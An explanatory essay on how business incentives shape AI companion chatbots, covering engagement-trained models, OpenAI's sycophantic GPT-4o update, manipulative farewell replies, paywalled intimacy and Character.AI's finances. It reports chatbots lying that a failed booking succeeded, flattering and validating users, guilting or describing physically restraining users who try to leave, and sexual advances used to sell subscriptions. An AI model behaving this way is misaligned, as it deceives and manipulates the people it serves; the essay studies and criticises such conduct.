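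Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't catch the problem. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved scores on those tests but did little to stop the behavior. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a separate setting about booking tickets, the chatbot stopped lying that a failed booking had gone through and started talking users out of the trip instead.

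The experiment is strong evidence that this can happen, but only weak evidence of how often it does. No real person gave feedback, the therapy conversations were one turn long, and the background details made susceptible users unusually easy to identify. Williams and colleagues report that the result holds even when the background text doesn't call these users gullible. A real app may have less information about a new user, but it may have a great deal about someone who has confided in it every night for a year.

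Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to a follow-up with real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's assistant, Meta AI, would get a heart from the user. They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted retention. A 10-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of the user being active in the second week. Retention is hard to train on because it is far removed from any single reply, so hearts served as a stand-in. This is an unusually explicit example of a business measure becoming a training target.

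In an A/B test, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28 percent more of them. Since only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, that means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 16 percent, and safety scores also fell.

The chatbot also began saying goodbye too soon. Users often give a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version used the word about four times as often as the original, sometimes in reply to gibberish, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta had picked this target for its link to retention. Training toward a business measure can thus distort a chatbot's behavior without making conversations longer.

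Han and colleagues compared kinds of conversation, not kinds of user, so their results don't show whether the chatbot treated susceptible people differently. Meta could check this by comparing how the original and trained versions reply to users who show signs of dependence and to similar users who don't.

### GPT-4o and the version called HH

OpenAI made a well-known mistake by combining users' ratings with an A/B test. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

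According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that, together with other changes, it weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test liked the model. None of the launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called that decision wrong.

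*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidates for the update and tested a handful on users. The winning version was called HH internally. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return the next day. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going.

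Users' daily returns are better evidence of a business motive than their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Daily use is close to what a company selling subscriptions needs, and OpenAI had come to treat it as an important measure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that tracking usage had been controversial inside the company when it began in early 2023. OpenAI says "usage patterns" are among the things it examines in A/B tests, but it attributes the release to positive signals from users. Neither OpenAI's account nor the Times's shows how much weight daily returns had in the decision.

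The rollback was also less complete than it looked, because it left a flattering model in use. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding, so the reasons for keeping GG had little to do with engagement.

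User preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before April. People involved in its training told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI trained it on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day (*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*). Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal science or reasoning tests. But users liked the model, and engineers kept relying on the method for later updates despite warnings from some staff.

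OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. This defense is reasonable, since people do go back to things that help them, but HH also did well on this measure.

OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. OpenAI later added reminders to take breaks, better detection of distress and alerts for parents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, when 0.1 percent of users still chose it every day. Some of them complained that the newer GPT-5.2 discouraged the kind of relationship they had built with GPT-4o.

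After those changes, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, telling staff that ChatGPT faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The goal counted people rather than hours, so OpenAI could in principle have met it with students who asked one question a day. This distinction matters because OpenAI's study with MIT had found the worst outcomes, on average, among the heaviest users. Still, the memo linked safer behavior to weaker numbers, and OpenAI announced around the same time that it would allow more "personality" and erotica for verified adults. OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025, which Gizmodo described as one step up from orange.

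OpenAI now reportedly wants staff to focus on short-term revenue rather than on gaining users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). If so, daily users may matter less when it chooses between versions, and subscription and advertising sales may matter more.

### Instructions and personas

A company can also change a chatbot's behavior without training it. Late on the Sunday after the GPT-4o release, OpenAI reduced the model's flattery by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. The full rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours. A company could just as quickly use a prompt to make a character ask more questions or say it misses the user.

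The method becomes more powerful as models get better at following instructions. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's characters violated their written descriptions in 26.6 percent of replies in the second version and 5.8 percent in the eighth. Meta's users write many of those descriptions themselves, so a possessive girlfriend character may be a user's idea rather than the company's.

There is little direct evidence that companies write prompts to raise a business measure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested whether manipulative farewell messages keep people talking, but the experiment used a chatbot that researchers had set up. A leaked prompt would show what a company told its chatbot to do, but not why. To establish the motive, an outsider would need to see the A/B test that came before the prompt change.

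### What companies keep to themselves

None of these companies reports training a chatbot on payments. Chai's labels came from messages and rejected replies, Meta's from annotators, hearts and continued conversations, and OpenAI's from thumbs ratings and preferences. Each of these signals may predict revenue, but the companies haven't published how well. A company could easily label replies by whether the user renewed a month later. But Han and colleagues' experience suggests that such a distant event would be hard to learn from, which may be one reason companies use other signals instead.

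Even the detailed accounts leave out important numbers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much weight it gave to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or how many extra daily users could outweigh a tester's objection. Nie and colleagues don't specify whether "depth" counts messages, minutes or something else. Chai's published results describe the app as of January 2024, and the company may have changed its targets since.

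Prosecutors may learn more than researchers have. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The most useful records would be those of versions that OpenAI tested but never released, because they could show whether the company has rejected a chatbot for how it treated users even though it brought more of them back each day.

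## Subscriptions and the user who stays

A flat subscription is a fixed fee for a period of access, usually a month or a year, no matter how much the subscriber uses the app. Suppose 1,000 people subscribe at $10 a month, and each month 20 percent of those remaining cancel. Then 1,000 people pay in the first month, 800 in the second and 640 in the third. Their payments eventually add up to $50,000, or $50 per subscriber. With price P and monthly churn c, the general formula is

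P + P(1 − c) + P(1 − c)² + … = P/c

Halving churn to 10 percent doubles the income to $100 per subscriber, which is as good for the company as doubling the price.

Conversation enters this calculation only as a cost. If an hour of it costs the company k in computing, and a subscriber talks for h hours a month, the company keeps

(P − kh)/c

Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month, 20 percent of subscribers cancel each month, and each hour of conversation costs the company 5 cents. A subscriber who talks for 40 hours a month costs $2 to serve, so the company earns $8 a month, or $40 over an average stay of five months. If a new version gets that person to talk for 80 hours a month, the company earns more overall only if the monthly cancellation rate falls below 15 percent. At 200 hours a month, the company earns nothing from the subscriber, however long they stay.

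Unlike subscription income, income from advertising and credits grows with use. An app that earns 8 cents in ads for each hour of use makes 3 cents after costs on every extra hour.

Churn also differs from person to person. Suppose half of new subscribers are casual and cancel at 30 percent a month, while the other half are attached to the app and cancel at 10 percent. Churn in the first month is still 20 percent, but the average subscriber now brings in about $67. The attached half provide three quarters of the revenue, and after a year they make up about 95 percent of the original subscribers still paying. The revenue is the same whether they stay because the app does them good or because they find it hard to leave.

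### When a user gets better

Some people cancel because they no longer need the app. Someone who subscribed after a breakup in January may be sleeping well and seeing friends by May, and so cancel. That cancellation looks the same in the company's churn figures as one from a person who found the chatbot useless.

Suppose an app that charges $10 a month loses 20 percent of its subscribers each month, 5 percent because they feel better and 15 percent for other reasons. A new version helps people recover twice as fast, so 10 percent a month now leave because they feel better. If nothing else changes, monthly churn rises to 25 percent and the average income from each subscriber falls from $50 to $40. The company earns more per subscriber only if the new version also cuts other cancellations by more than 5 percentage points. That could happen, since an app that works should disappoint fewer people.

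Recommendations could also make up the loss, but it would take a lot of them. Out of 100 subscribers, 40 would now leave feeling better instead of 25, and the company would take in $1,000 less. The 15 additional subscribers who leave feeling better would have to bring in 25 new ones at $40 each.

A yearly plan delays the conflict between the company's revenue and the user's recovery until renewal. Before that, the company earns nothing more by keeping a subscriber talking, and it spends less on computing if they recover and stop using the app.

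A company that uses A/B tests to lower churn may reject the version that helps people faster. Asking people why they cancel would reduce this risk, though many won't answer.

### Character.AI's accounts

Character.AI's bankruptcy has made public figures of a kind that companion companies usually keep private. The company filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026, which lets it keep operating while a court supervises a sale. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Its legal troubles include lawsuits by families whose children died by suicide or harmed themselves.

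A day later, its chief executive, Colin Adams, filed a sworn declaration about its finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) gives its revenue figures. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the costs, relying on 404 Media's reporting of the declaration.

| Item | Amount per month | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | $2.8 million | August 2026 |
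| Advertising revenue | $2.5 million | August 2026 |
| Computing | About $7.0 million | Average, January to August 2026 |
| Salaries and benefits | About $2.5 million | Average, January to August 2026 |
| Operating loss | $8 to $9 million | August 2026 |

Total monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August, so computing alone cost at least $13 million more than the company took in over the eight months.

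Legal bills added to Character.AI's losses, but the company would have lost money without them. Computing and salaries together averaged about $9.5 million a month, so even in its best month the company would have lost about $4 million before legal costs. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company itself described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

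The main problem seems to have been how few people paid. At $9.99 a month, $2.8 million in monthly subscription revenue comes to about 280,000 subscribers, or one in 43 of the app's roughly 12 million monthly users. (The number would be higher if the revenue figure excludes app store fees.) Computing cost about 58 cents a month per user, so one subscription covered 17 average users, but the app had 43 users for every subscriber. Advertising brought in another 21 cents per user, which left revenue 14 cents per user below computing costs.

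Subscribers who talked a lot were probably still profitable. According to the declaration, active users average about 120 minutes a day on Character.AI. If that were true of all 12 million every day, an hour of use would cost about one cent in computing. Sherwood News reported much less use among younger users, who visited 26 times a month for about 18 minutes each time, or under eight hours a month. If everyone used the app that little, an hour would cost about 7.5 cents. Even at that rate, a subscriber who talked for two hours a day would cost $4.50 a month and pay $9.99. Subscribers also get voice calls, which presumably cost more than text.

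Under a flat fee, heavy use lowers a company's profit, but not by much. If each hour of conversation costs the company 2 cents, getting $10 subscribers to talk for 90 hours a month instead of 60 raises total profit if monthly churn falls from 20 percent to below 18.6 percent. A subscription company therefore has a reason to encourage longer conversations if they make people even slightly less likely to cancel.

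Better retention alone wouldn't have covered Character.AI's losses. If churn had halved and the same number of people had kept joining, the number of subscribers would eventually have doubled, adding $2.8 million a month in revenue, about a third of what the company was losing.

Instead, it cut costs by moving to cheaper chips and adapting openly available models rather than building its own. Its computing bill fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in 2026. Koebler argues that the cuts made the product worse and still didn't work. The savings may also have been smaller than they look, because the app was losing users. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* gives 20 million monthly users for February 2025. At that count, computing cost about 50 cents per user each month in 2025, and it rose to 58 cents in 2026.

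Part of the fall in users came from Character.AI's limits on minors. In October 2025 it began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18, and it eventually ended them. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected about 10 percent of the app's 20 million users to leave as a result. Those 2 million people would account for a quarter of the drop to 12 million, although some minors had probably claimed to be adults. It is also unclear whether the company counted the 12 million before or after the change.

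The limits don't seem to have hurt subscriptions much. The company's annualized revenue in mid-2025 was about $30 million, or $2.5 million a month, most of it from subscriptions. Subscriptions alone brought in $2.8 million in August 2026, after the company had increased its marketing. They might have grown faster without the limits, but advertising accounted for most of the growth in revenue over that year. Losing teenagers who talk a lot and pay nothing costs a company that depends on subscriptions relatively little. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, said the limits weren't "a very hard decision".

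The company still had $59.4 million in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*), enough for about seven months at August's rate of loss. Users could still subscribe, and *An Update on Character.ai* (Character.AI Team, 2026) said billing was unchanged for now. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid worth just over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International (2026). The whole bid is slightly less than a year of subscription revenue at August's rate. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

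### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Most people who try a companion app eventually leave it. In *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, Rijo (2026) cites a court filing that puts Character.ai's current and past users at about 163 million, nearly 14 times the number active in a given month. Users end many conversations before they cancel for good, and some apps try to prolong those conversations.

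Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied these moments in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 percent of conversations in two newer datasets. More than half of the longest conversations included a goodbye. An app that responds to goodbyes therefore reaches its most engaged users most often.

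The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the chatbot and send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies to the goodbyes and counted the manipulative ones.

| App | Manipulative replies | Showed ads | Sold premium add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|
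| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The study's main figure, 37.4 percent, is the average of the first five apps. With Flourish included, it would be about 31 percent.

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public good as well as profit. At the time, it had no ads and sold no premium add-ons, so it had little to gain directly from longer conversations. Its source of funding is unclear. The coders expected Flourish to do better, but generous coding is unlikely to explain a score of zero out of 200. The result shows that a companion app can let users leave. But Flourish differs from the others in both purpose and funding, so we can't tell from one such app which of the two made the difference.

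The test may also exaggerate how manipulative the other apps are. The researchers had told GPT-4o to ask follow-up questions and invite detailed replies, but it then left abruptly after four exchanges. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and a person might well react to such an exit with "You're leaving already?" The study did not compare the apps' replies with human ones. A chatbot that acts out physically holding the user back is harder to excuse, and this happened in about one in seven of the manipulative replies.

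### Testing the tactics on people

Three preregistered experiments, with plans published in advance, tested the effects of such replies. In the main one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with a polite farewell or with one of five tactics from the apps, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They didn't know that staying would earn them a small bonus.

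The messages and seconds in the table below come from this experiment. The intent to quit comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one exchange from a made-up app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in apps | Messages after goodbye | Seconds after goodbye | Intent to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
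| None | Wishes the user a calm day | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | Has "one more thing" to tell the user | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | Complains about not getting an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | Asks if the user is leaving already | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | Begs the user not to go | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
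| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – | – |

(The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. The intent to quit in the first row is for a more neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now.")

All five tactics kept people longer than the polite farewell. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after the most effective tactic, compared with 0.23 after the polite farewell. This is the widely quoted "14 times" increase, and it is large mainly because people wrote almost nothing after a polite farewell. The most effective tactic kept them about 80 seconds longer.

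People kept writing out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Those told that Jessie had one more thing to say wanted to know what it was. The other tactics tended to make people angry, and anger led them to write more, often to correct the chatbot, but not to stay longer. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent were polite about it. After Jessie described grabbing one participant's arm, the participant suggested talking again after 8 p.m.

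The remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, compared 5-minute and 15-minute chats. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after both, so it doesn't require a strong bond. Pleas and guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same character for a year, but none of the experiments tested that.

### Where the replies come from

De Freitas and colleagues write that companies "exploit" farewells, but acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how the replies arise. A developer may have asked for them, training on what keeps users writing may have favored them, or the model may be imitating fiction, in which jealous lovers often beg people to stay.

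Some of the evidence points to imitation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users may have written some of them to be possessive. The arm-grabbing reply is also written as a stage direction, as is common in online role-play.

Training for longer conversations does not easily explain Chai's result. Chai had published a reward model for that purpose, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five that sold add-ons. Chai may have changed its methods by the time of the study. Or its reward model may have learned that people who say goodbye usually leave whatever the chatbot replies, and so scored clingy answers little higher than others.

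On two apps, the replies appeared after only four exchanges in more than half of the conversations, so anyone testing those apps would have seen them quickly. Researchers could learn more about where the replies come from by giving the same character description to several apps. If the character lets users leave on one app and pressures them to stay on another, the difference comes from the company's model or instructions rather than from the character's author.

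### Whether a clingy goodbye pays

A company that sells flat subscriptions earns nothing directly from 80 more seconds of conversation. Those seconds cost it a fraction of a cent, and they raise revenue only if they make people less likely to cancel. Most of the tactics seem more likely to make people cancel. Begging the user to stay raised intent to quit by 24 points and holding them back raised it by 28, and both made people more inclined to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. If begging raised actual churn from 10 to 11 percent, a $10 subscriber would bring in $91 in total instead of $100, and the company would gain about 26 seconds of conversation.

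An app with ads can earn money from those seconds. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates, both showed ads, while Replika and Character.AI did not. But Chai showed ads too, and five apps are too few to establish a pattern. All five also sold premium add-ons, so longer conversations gave them more chances to sell to people who weren't yet paying.

Intent to quit only roughly predicts cancellations. The participants had no history with the app and read a single exchange. A user who chose a possessive character may like hearing that it misses them, and a very lonely user may dislike the pleading but stay anyway. No companion app company has published cancellation rates for users who got such replies and users who didn't.

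The "one more thing" reply best suits a subscription business. It kept people longest and didn't measurably raise their intent to quit, though it was compared with a rather curt neutral reply and might have looked worse against a warmer one. Its effect may fade with repetition, because a subscriber who gets this reply every night for a month has many chances to notice the intent behind it. According to a later summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation once they sense an intent to manipulate them.

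## Upgrades, credits and paid intimacy

A flat subscription brings in the same money whatever the user and the character talk about. Most companion apps also sell extras, and a conversation can lead up to a sale. Some sell subscription tiers that unlock features. For example, the character might be a friend to free users and a girlfriend to subscribers. Some sell prepaid credits that users spend on each message or image. Others sell gifts for the character, such as a dress or a sofa, which the character then reacts to.

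Suppose two apps each have 50 paying users. One app charges 2 cents a message, and its users send 500 messages a month. The other charges $10 a month for a tier that unlocks romance. Both take in $500 a month, but they profit from different changes:

| Change | App selling credits | App selling a tier |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $500 |
| The same 50 people send 1,000 messages each | $1,000 | $500 |
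| Another 30 people buy on impulse and send only 100 messages each | $560 | $800 |

Longer conversations double the income of the app that sells credits. The subscription app earns nothing extra from them, but it collects a full month's price even from people who lose interest the same evening. It therefore profits most from the moment just before the paywall, when the user wants to see what comes next. If it sold only a $70 yearly plan, those 30 impulse purchases would bring in $2,100.

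Users buy gifts when they want to please the character, and a gift costs the company almost nothing to supply. If half of the original 50 buy a $3 dress for the character's birthday, either app takes in another $75 from very short conversations.

Real apps mix these methods. Many give free users a daily allowance of messages, as Chai did, so even an app that sells tiers benefits from long conversations. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman's AI boyfriend would block her angrily during arguments, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. The company may not have planned this, but the message limit lets it profit from the quarrel.

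Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested how five companion apps sell such extras. In November 2025 they opened accounts on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, bought a little in-app currency, then subscribed and canceled. Each app had its own currency, which makes it harder to see what something costs. It can also give users a reason to come back by leaving them with unspent currency, such as the 30 coins left when someone buys 100 and spends 70 on an outfit.

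Some paywalls appeared only after the user had become curious. Paradot notified a tester that the character was forming memories, then showed an upgrade pitch when the tester clicked to see them. Linky put its free daily coins on the subscription screen, so anyone collecting them would see the offer each time.

### Replika's paywall

Replika let people chat for free but charged for romance. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists its prices as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could make the character their partner or spouse and exchange erotic messages with it. Roughly half of all users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika.

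Around September 2022, Replika's characters began sending selfies, including erotic ones. Some users got a blurred picture they hadn't asked for, followed by an offer of the paid plan. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched 35,105 negative reviews on Google Play and found 800 that complained of sexual harassment by the chatbot. In 93 of these, the reviewer described romantic or sexual advances followed by a subscription offer. At the seventh message, one character said it "missed" the reviewer and offered blurred lingerie pictures. Another reviewer had chosen a brother as their companion to avoid being hit on, but the character still flirted.

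Complaints of harassment never made up more than 3 percent of a month's reviews, and reviews can't show how many people were happy to buy the pictures. The flirting may have come from training, because Luka had fine-tuned its model on users' feedback and some users presumably liked being flirted with. But someone at the company had to build the feature that blurred photographs and attached a subscription offer to them, so that feature is better evidence of a commercial motive than the flirting.

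On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk to minors, and it later fined the company €5 million. Luka removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man who had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, during a three-year relationship. In early February, the chatbot began to reject him.

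Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company didn't yet see how to make such powerful models both unfiltered and safe for everyone. Users replied with screenshots of ads promising flirting and role-play (The Decoder, *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*). Some had bought a yearly plan in January and lost its main attraction in February. There were no automatic refunds, so customers had to dispute the charge with Apple one by one, according to giovanh's *Replika your money or your wife* (2023).

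Seven weeks later, Kuyda let anyone who had joined before February 1 switch back to the old version. She told users that the change had been "incredibly hurtful", as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. The compromise placated the customers most likely to cancel or demand refunds and kept erotic role-play away from newcomers, some of whom might be minors. It is unclear how much Luka acted out of sympathy and how much to protect its revenue, since both motives favored the same decision.

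### How users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023 and compared those from before and after the removal:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |
| Posts with terms linked to poor mental health | 0.13% | 0.65% |

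Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. In 60, the writer was sad about changes to their Replika, and 40 described losing it completely. But after the removal, 321 posts mentioned refunds and only 63 used mental health terms, which suggests that many people were also reacting as customers who hadn't got what they had paid for. People who didn't mind the change had little reason to post, so the posts probably underrepresent them.

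The researchers then asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. On a scale from 0 to 100, users rated how much they expected to mourn at 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 55 for a favorite game character. They expected to mourn their Replika more than a favorite app, but to be about equally disappointed at losing either.

In a separate experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined their companion turning cold rated their mourning at 51 on average, compared with 8 for those who imagined it staying the same. An option to restore the old companion lowered the average from 51 to 39. The update was imaginary, but the result suggests that Luka's partial restoration would have helped only somewhat, even if it had come immediately.

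In another of the studies, users mourned more when they felt their companion had become someone else, and the increase was steeper among subscribers. Paying probably didn't cause their attachment, since people who are already attached are more likely to subscribe. Even so, changing the product may hurt a company's paying customers most.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to investigate Luka. Their complaint is 67 pages long, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

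The groups allege that Luka advertised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misrepresented research and used testimonials from people who don't exist. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) adds that several of the advertisements were aimed at teenagers, although Replika is meant for adults. The complaint also alleges that characters sent blurred "romantic" images that led to an offer of the premium plan, and that prompts to upgrade came at especially emotional or sexual moments. Chow's *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (2025) reports that Luka didn't respond to several requests for comment.

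These accusations come from groups that campaign for regulation. The 93 reviews independently support the accusation about blurred images. The accusation about timing is harder to check, because a prompt that appears after every 20 messages would sometimes coincide with an emotional moment by chance. Luka's records of what triggered each prompt could resolve the question.

Rauh and colleagues found a milder version of the same approach still in use in November 2025. Replika's subscription screens showed the user's character in the background, and the character reacted happily when the user bought things for it.

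### What romance earns

In the first half of 2026, 214 romantic and sexual companion apps earned an estimated $162.8 million through app stores. Zeta earned the most, $33 million, or about a fifth of the total. The other 213 averaged roughly $610,000 each. Sensor Tower estimated that companion apps of all kinds earned $150 million in the first quarter alone, which suggests that romantic and sexual apps account for around half of the category's revenue, although the two estimates may not cover the same apps.

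These totals combine subscriptions, credits and gifts but exclude payments on the web. Explicit services have a particular reason to sell on the web, because Apple and Google restrict pornography in their app stores. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, estimated a much larger total, with the UK's AI companion sector alone earning about £1.3 billion in 2024. Web payments can hardly explain a gap that large, so the institute presumably counted a much wider range of businesses.

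Many of the web services are tiny. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (June 2026) draws on interviews with four people who built their own. One of them, Noé Campo, built Seewa AI in three weeks. It allows 10 free messages a day and charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month for more. Users can design a character's body for free, but a paywall appears when they click "create". If someone stops writing for several days, the app sends an email based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

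Seewa's daily limit on free messages has brought in little revenue so far. The app had nearly 400 users and made about $100 a month, which means at most eight subscribers. Its users had sent about 5,000 messages in total, or 13 each, barely more than one day's free allowance. HereHaven, built by Dennis Colley, instead makes messages free and unlimited and charges for longer replies, more personas and several chats at once.

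Heavy use is easier to find on OpenCharacter, which has about 100,000 users. Its founder, Minh Luong, told the Bureau that the average user spent about 30 minutes a day there and the top 1 percent spent three to four hours. That group would account for only 6 to 8 percent of total time on the site. Luong, who has since sold the site, thought that "all the incentives" favored designs that keep people on it longer.

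The developers' age limits were loose. Colley described HereHaven's core users as "16 to 25, give or take". Rudolf Fancsiki had raised the declared minimum age on AICHIKI from 13 to 16, and thought stronger checks would only drive users away. OpenCharacter collected no data on age, but Luong believed its users were fairly young and most chats were romantic or sexual.

Teenagers probably bring such sites little subscription revenue, since Character.AI's subscriptions held up after it restricted minors. But a small site also needs an audience to attract more users or find a buyer, and teenagers who never pay still add to that audience.

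### Affection levels at xAI

Some apps make users spend time as well as money to gain intimacy. In a separate assessment of Grok, Common Sense Media (2026) found that companion characters such as Ani have relationship levels and "streaks" that unlock special clothing. Linky, Paradot and Replika also have levels. Users move up a level by talking to the companion, and a subscriber who is close to the next level has a reason to renew.

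The testers also found that Grok used push notifications to continue sexual scenarios. Over long conversations, the companions meant for teenagers began replying with the adult companions' voices and explicit content. A 19-year-old participant of Chen and Hiniker's told his Grok companion that he felt a bit down. Its reply made him feel better, but it asked for more and added, "I've got all the time for you."

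Some evidence links the companions to a business metric. Elon Musk championed "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to Grok, according to two people cited in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Former employees told the newspaper that xAI released its sexualized companions as part of the same push for popularity. Levels that rise with use would suit that metric well. But the former employees' accounts are about the companions in general, so they don't establish why xAI added levels. Games have used levels for decades, and a developer could easily have copied them without thinking about the metric.

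Musk has offered a different justification, predicting that the companions would raise the birth rate by helping people connect in real life, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*. An affection level seems poorly suited to that goal, since it rewards time spent with the character rather than with other people.

*The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that sexual content makes up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That figure doesn't measure how popular Grok's companions are, because people also use Grok to make sexual images.

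### GPT-4o for subscribers

OpenAI put a familiar personality behind a paywall, probably without planning to. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had grown attached to the older model and protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. Free users who wanted it back had to subscribe for about $20 a month.

The protests resembled those at Replika but seem to have been milder. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Reddit posts about the two changes. Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion was gone altogether. On both apps, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health.

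Keeping an old model like GPT-4o running costs money, so it was reasonable on cost alone for OpenAI to limit it to subscribers. The limit may also have sold some subscriptions. At the end, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and at $20 each they would pay $2 million a month, though many of them probably had other reasons to subscribe too. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, so people who had subscribed to keep it got about six months of access.

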